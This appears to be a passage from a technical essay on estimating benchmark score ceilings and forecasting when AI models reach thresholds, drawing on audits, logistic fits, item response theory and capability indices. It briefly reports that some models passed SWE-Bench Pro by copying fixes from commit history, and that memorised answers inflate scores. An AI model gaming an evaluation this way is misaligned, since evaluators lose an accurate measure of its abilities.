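An audit by Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, suggests about the same ceiling. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. An AI judge assessed the patches independently of the tests. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the patches the judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered wrong. A rejection rate of 24% implies a ceiling of 76%. With only 30 tasks, the standard error is about 8 points, so the close match with OpenAI's reviews is partly luck.

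The record was about four points above these estimates. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of the tasks whose tests or descriptions should have kept a correct fix from passing. That is at least 15 to 20% of those tasks, compared with at least 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Because these figures are minimums, the true difference between the benchmarks could be smaller.

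Less contamination is one possible reason for the difference. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete original fix. Some faulty tasks are also harder to pass by guessing. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions always fails.

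A model can pass even the most misleading task by looking up the answer, so such tasks don't limit the score unless the evaluator prevents this. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code. Epoch AI prevents this in its SWE-bench Verified runs by deleting the later history and blocking internet access.

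Scores on DeepSWE suggest that SWE-Bench Pro does not measure programming skill alone. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests reject only 1.1% of correct fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE and Claude Fable 5 scored 69.7%, but on SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 led 80.0% to 64.6%. The tasks differ, and one model may be better at one kind, but a reversal this large would also fit some models remembering, finding or guessing SWE-Bench Pro's hidden requirements more often than others.

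### What an audit can add to a curve fit

A forecaster at the start of 2026 might have drawn a logistic curve through o3's 71.7% at the end of 2024 and the 80.9% scored a year later. The next table shows the forecasts this would have produced with different ceilings. The lowest ceiling is implied by OpenAI's audit, and 92.5% is the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's error estimate.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per year | Predicted score in early April 2026 | Predicted date for 90% |
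|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 83% | June 2027 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 83% | October 2027 |
| 92.5% | 0.7 | 83% | April 2028 |
| 83.6% | 1.6 | 82% | never |

The actual score in early April was 93.9%. No ceiling would have made this forecast accurate, because the growth rate for 2025 was far too low to match the later scores. But the audited ceiling hurt the forecast most, since it ruled out a score that a model reached within two months. Pimpale and colleagues, who had fitted more of the earlier scores, had expected 90% around March 2026.

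The audit would have been more useful as evidence about f, the share of flawed tasks. Forecasting the benchmark score also requires c, the chance of passing a flawed task, which depends on the model as well as the grader. GPT-5.2 passed about 38% of the flawed tasks and Opus 5 at least 76%, which give ceilings of 90% and 96% in the formula. A standard logistic curve has a fixed ceiling, but a soft ceiling can rise as models get better at guessing the hidden details and as more of the answers enter their training data.

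For a forecast of programming ability, the forecaster can avoid c by dropping the flawed tasks. This requires knowing which tasks are flawed, not just how many. Old results usually record which tasks each model passed, so the forecaster could recalculate every score on the 418 remaining tasks and fit a curve with a ceiling near 100%. The scores would be higher, partly because the dropped tasks are ones that o3 struggled with. Contamination of the remaining tasks could still inflate the scores.

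This approach also makes the reviewers' mistakes less harmful. If they wrongly call a sound task impossible, dropping it loses one task's worth of information. Subtracting it from the ceiling instead makes the ceiling too low, and a few dozen such mistakes make the curve exclude scores that models can reach.

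## Ways to fit the curve when the ceiling is uncertain

Forecasters can still give a useful completion date when they know that a benchmark has faults but not how much those faults lower the highest possible score. They can include the uncertainty in the forecast, adjust the scores so that the ceiling is close to 100%, or use information from other benchmarks. Their options depend mostly on whether anyone kept the results for individual questions.

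### A probability distribution for the ceiling

A forecaster can draw many ceilings from a range of plausible values, fit a curve with each and collect the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for RE-Bench. Ceilings at or below the threshold give no date, so the forecast needs both a date and the chance that the score never reaches the threshold.

Suppose the best score is 50% and rising by 25 points a year, and the forecaster considers every ceiling from 85% to 100% equally likely. A curve with a lower ceiling needs a higher growth rate to match the latest score and slope.

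| Ceiling | Growth rate per year | Years until 80% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 1.06 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 92.5% | 1.09 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.13 | 1.7 | never |
| 85% | 1.21 | 2.0 | never |

Every draw reaches a score of 80%, with a median wait of 1.6 years and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 1.9 years. A third of the draws never reach 90%. If the forecaster counts those as later than any date, the median wait for 90% is 3.1 years and the interval runs from 2.3 years to "never". Leaving them out would shorten the median to 2.6 years and hide the one-in-three chance of never reaching 90%.

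These figures cover only uncertainty about the ceiling. A full forecast would also resample the scores, as Pimpale and colleagues did, and draw a new ceiling for each resample.

An audit can replace the guessed range. Suppose reviewers check 100 random questions and find eight whose keys reject correct answers. If the forecaster initially treated every error rate b as equally likely, the updated distribution for b is a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 93. The ceiling then averages 91%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and has a 31% chance of being 90% or lower. Checking 400 questions and finding 32 faulty keys would reduce that chance to about 10%.

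The beta distribution covers sampling error but not the reviewers' mistakes. FrontierMath's early reviewers missed most of its faults, and models passed most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers had rejected. A forecaster should therefore widen the distribution in both directions. For example, if the beta distribution gives a 31% chance that the ceiling is below 90%, allowing a 20% chance that the reviewers missed enough faults to put it there raises the total to 45%.

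The main objection is that the forecaster still has to judge how far to widen it.

### Repairing questions and rescoring old models

The evaluator can instead drop or correct the faulty questions and recalculate every past score. Dropping a question requires only a record of which models passed it. If the evaluator rewords a question, the models must be run again, which may no longer be possible. When the author of WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, added older models to the results, he had to leave out Gemini 1.0 Ultra because Google no longer offered it, and o1-pro because it cost too much to run.

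Scoring only the new models on a repaired benchmark creates a false jump in the series. For example, a benchmark might have a ceiling of 90%, and two models released six months apart might truly solve 70% and 79.4% of its questions, a growth rate of 1 per year. They would score 63% and 71.4% on the faulty version. If the evaluator repairs the benchmark between the two releases and doesn't rescore the first model, the series goes from 63% to 79.4%. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate a growth rate of 1.6 per year.

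When Epoch AI repaired two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it avoided most of this issue by updating old scores as well. Two versions of GPT-5.2 got both problems right, which is worth about 4 percentage points on a set of 48. Epoch reran only the models that had scored over 10%, which saved money with little loss of accuracy, since a model that solves fewer than one problem in ten would gain only about 0.2 points on average from another try.

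Repairs can also change the mix of questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 300 in Tiers 1–3. If the dropped problems were unusually hard or easy, the new scores measure a slightly different ability. A forecaster predicting the score on the original version must also convert the result back.

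### Counting what any model has solved

A forecaster with results for individual questions can instead count the questions that at least one model has passed at least once, which is cheaper because it requires no experts. As with the pooled FrontierMath runs, these questions' share of the benchmark is a lower bound on the ceiling if graders never accept wrong answers.

Lucky guesses inflate this bound. On a four-option test, ten runs of pure guessing would pass 94% of the questions at least once, including those with wrong keys. Epoch AI therefore limits the method to benchmarks where guessing almost never works. Even a 1% chance of a lucky answer on each run would have been enough to pass 72% of the problems over the 127 runs that Epoch AI pooled on FrontierMath.

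The overlap between runs suggests that luck played a much smaller part. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, by model or source, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of them. Counting only those 140 lowers the bound from 57% to 48%, but makes it less sensitive to a single lucky answer.

Memorised answers inflate the bound too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared models on questions whose answer keys were probably wrong. One reward model, a system trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of these keys, while similar systems agreed with 38%. The cause could be leaked answers or too much tuning for these benchmarks. Either way, including this model in the count would make most of the faulty questions look sound.

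Even if no model solves a task through luck or memorisation, the bound is too low while models are weak, so it works best as the lower end of a distribution of possible ceilings. In Epoch AI's runs, 87% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had been solved by at least one model. In the worked example, a bound of 87% would rule out ceilings from 85% to 87% and reduce the chance of never reaching 90% from 33% to 23%.

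### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

When the floor and ceiling are known, the forecaster can rescale the scores before fitting. For a single benchmark with no floor, this gives the same least-squares curve as fixing L at the known ceiling. Rescaling is more useful when a benchmark's tasks have different limits, as WeirdML's do. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI rescaled each WeirdML result with the usual formula for normalised scores, using the guessing rates and maxima supplied with the benchmark and counting scores below the guessing rate as zero. It then estimated each AI model's ability from the rescaled scores.

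A wrong maximum can change these scores a great deal. One WeirdML task is to predict the result of a chess game from its moves. WeirdML's author says that always guessing a win for White scores about 50%, and that models have struggled to get above 80%, although he thinks a better approach could. With 50% as the floor, a raw score of 74% becomes 80% if the maximum is 80%, 60% if it is 90%, and 48% if it is 100%. Rescaling also increases noise. When the floor and the maximum are only 30 points apart, a random error of 3 points becomes one of 10.

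WeirdML's overall limit comes from past results. In a later test that let models explore the data and try out code before submitting it, GPT-5.5 averaged 88.3%. WeirdML compares this with a "known per-task upper bound" of 92.3%, the average of the best scores any model has achieved on each of the 17 tasks. Models have already reached those scores, so unless luck inflated some of them, 92.3% is a lower bound on the ceiling. In the same test, GPT-5.5 beat the previous best on one task. Epoch AI's formula does not cap rescaled scores, so a new record can produce one above 100%.

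The main objection to rescaling is that it treats an estimated ceiling as a known one. A forecaster can reduce this problem by repeating the analysis with several ceiling values.

### Giving each question its own ceiling

The theory of educational testing offers a more detailed model, which estimates a separate curve for each question. In the notation used for benchmarks, the chance that a test-taker with ability C gets credit on question i is

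Pᵢ(C) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(αᵢ(C − Dᵢ)).

Dᵢ is the question's difficulty and αᵢ is its slope. The lower limit cᵢ allows for guessing. The upper limit dᵢ is the chance that an extremely able test-taker gets credit, so the average of dᵢ over all questions is the benchmark's ceiling.

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added the upper limit to an older model. The addition improved the fit on only two of four data sets and barely affected the estimates of students' abilities. The upper limit allows for careless slips by able students in human testing, and on AI benchmarks it can also account for errors in the answer key, which may be much more common than slips.

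The upper limits are hard to estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that only test-takers near the bottom of the ability scale provide information about a question's lower limit, so adding more questions doesn't help. By the same reasoning, only very strong models provide information about the upper limit, which forecasters don't have in a benchmark's early years.

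When data are sparse, many analysts set the curve's upper and lower limits themselves, according to *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, a help page for the test-analysis software Winsteps. Forecasters cannot use the standard likelihood-ratio test to decide whether the ceiling dᵢ is below 1, because 1 is at the edge of the allowed range (*New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning*, 2023).

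Large samples make the curve's upper and lower limits easier to estimate. In *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, Culpepper (2015) found support for estimating both limits in large surveys and applied the method to 7,491 adolescents' answers about bullying. But AI evaluators rarely have results from more than a few hundred models.

Land and Bikel studied 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the models' abilities from questions that stronger models tended to get right more often, with every upper limit fixed at 1. They then fitted each question separately, but the estimated upper limits were unstable, and one question with a wrong answer key got a limit of 0.73. So they fitted each question twice more, once with the limit fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fit better. This happens when stronger models are less likely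 to agree with the key.

The method flagged 874 questions. Another AI model judged 81% of them to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% of those with a single best answer were mislabelled. On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged six of 165 questions, or about 4%. If all six answer keys were wrong, the ceiling would be about 96%, close to GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3%, but nobody in the study checked those six by hand.

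The method needs many models with a wide range of abilities. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with wrong answer keys fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

The main objection is that a misconception shared by strong models can make a correct key look wrong. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the flags only to decide which questions people should check first.

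### Combining benchmarks on one ability scale

A forecaster can also measure progress on many benchmarks at once, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, and then work out what it means for one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI uses the same sigmoid as Ho and colleagues, σ(α(C − D)), and estimates all the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) together. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

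Forecasters extend the capability trend of the leading models, convert it into scores with the benchmark's curve, and multiply those scores by the ceiling if there is no floor. A wrong ceiling on one benchmark has limited influence on the trend. When Ho and colleagues refitted their version to 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median trend was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64.

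The sigmoid has no ceiling parameter and levels off at 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes rescaling scores for known error rates, but this cannot correct for undiscovered errors. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary less as the expected score approaches 100%. If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, it is only 2 points at 99%. A model expected to score 99% but held to 90% by a grader ceiling therefore scores 4.5 standard deviations too low. The fit then has to compensate by estimating a lower capability for the model, a harder benchmark, a flatter curve, or more noise.

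The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an independent extension of Epoch's index that includes guessing floors but no ceilings. The lab proposes adding ceilings, either fixed or estimated, so that saturation doesn't show up in the fit as extreme difficulty.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the sigmoid 86.4%, and both had typical errors of about 10 points. The sigmoid's AIC was better by 18, but they concluded that the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. Both curves end at 100%, so this comparison doesn't test for a lower ceiling.

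The choice of shape still affects the forecast date. If a straight line and a sigmoid with a growth rate of 1 per year have the same slope at 50%, the line takes 1.8 years to go from 50% to 95%, and the sigmoid takes 2.9 years.

A combined scale has other weaknesses for forecasting. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models have done well, which would make the predicted dates too late. A single ability number also doesn't capture specialised skills. For example, the predicted SWE-bench Verified score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too low.

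The forecaster also has to choose a trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth shapes to results on METR's tasks and found that all four fit equally well. A linear trend gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years of human work, and a quadratic trend gave July 2028 to March 2032.

### Wrong answers that graders accept

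Most audits start from answers that graders rejected, so they miss wrong answers that graders accepted. The item method can miss them too, because Land and Bikel left out 1,685 questions on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, usually the one in the key. If the key and the models shared a mistake on one of these questions, the fitted curves could not reveal it.

This gap affects estimates of ability more than estimates of the ceiling. In the earlier regrading example, a model that scored 88% had truly solved 97% of the questions, which put the ceiling at 90.7%. If 3% of its accepted answers were wrong, it truly solved 94.4%, and the ceiling falls only to 90.5%.

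Reviewers can check for this by including a random sample of accepted answers. If they find no mistakes in 100 of them, the error rate among accepted answers is probably below 3%.

### Preventing the forecaster from choosing the answer

A ceiling based on judgement gives the forecaster room to choose the result. In the worked example, the chance of never reaching 90% is one in three if the ceiling is assumed to lie between 85% and 100%. The chance rises to one in two if the range starts at 80%, and falls to one in six if it starts at 88%. All of these ranges could seem reasonable for a benchmark with an unknown number of faults.

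Forecasters can limit their freedom to adjust the ceiling by publishing their probability distribution for it, and the evidence behind that distribution, before they fit the curve. They should also say what would make them change the distribution, such as a new audit or a record score well above the assumed ceiling, so that readers can tell a planned revision from an excuse for a failed forecast.

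A forecaster could also compare ceilings by how well the curve fitted with each one predicts held-back scores. Epoch AI tested eight trend shapes this way, fitting each to the early data, predicting the later results, then adding one more observation and repeating. It chose prediction error over the next six months as its main measure before comparing the shapes.

Six months is usually too short to tell which ceiling is right. In the worked example, the curves with ceilings of 85% and 100% both start at 50% and reach 61.5% and 62.2% after six months. The standard error on a 500-question benchmark is about 2 points, so one score at that point can't distinguish them. After two years, the curves are 8 points apart, at 80% and 88%.

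It is better to test the whole procedure on benchmarks whose later scores are already known, using only the evidence available early on. On SWE-bench Verified, a rule that subtracts every flawed task from 100% would set the ceiling too low, since models later scored far above it. On FrontierMath, a rule that subtracts only the errors known in 2025 would set the ceiling too high.
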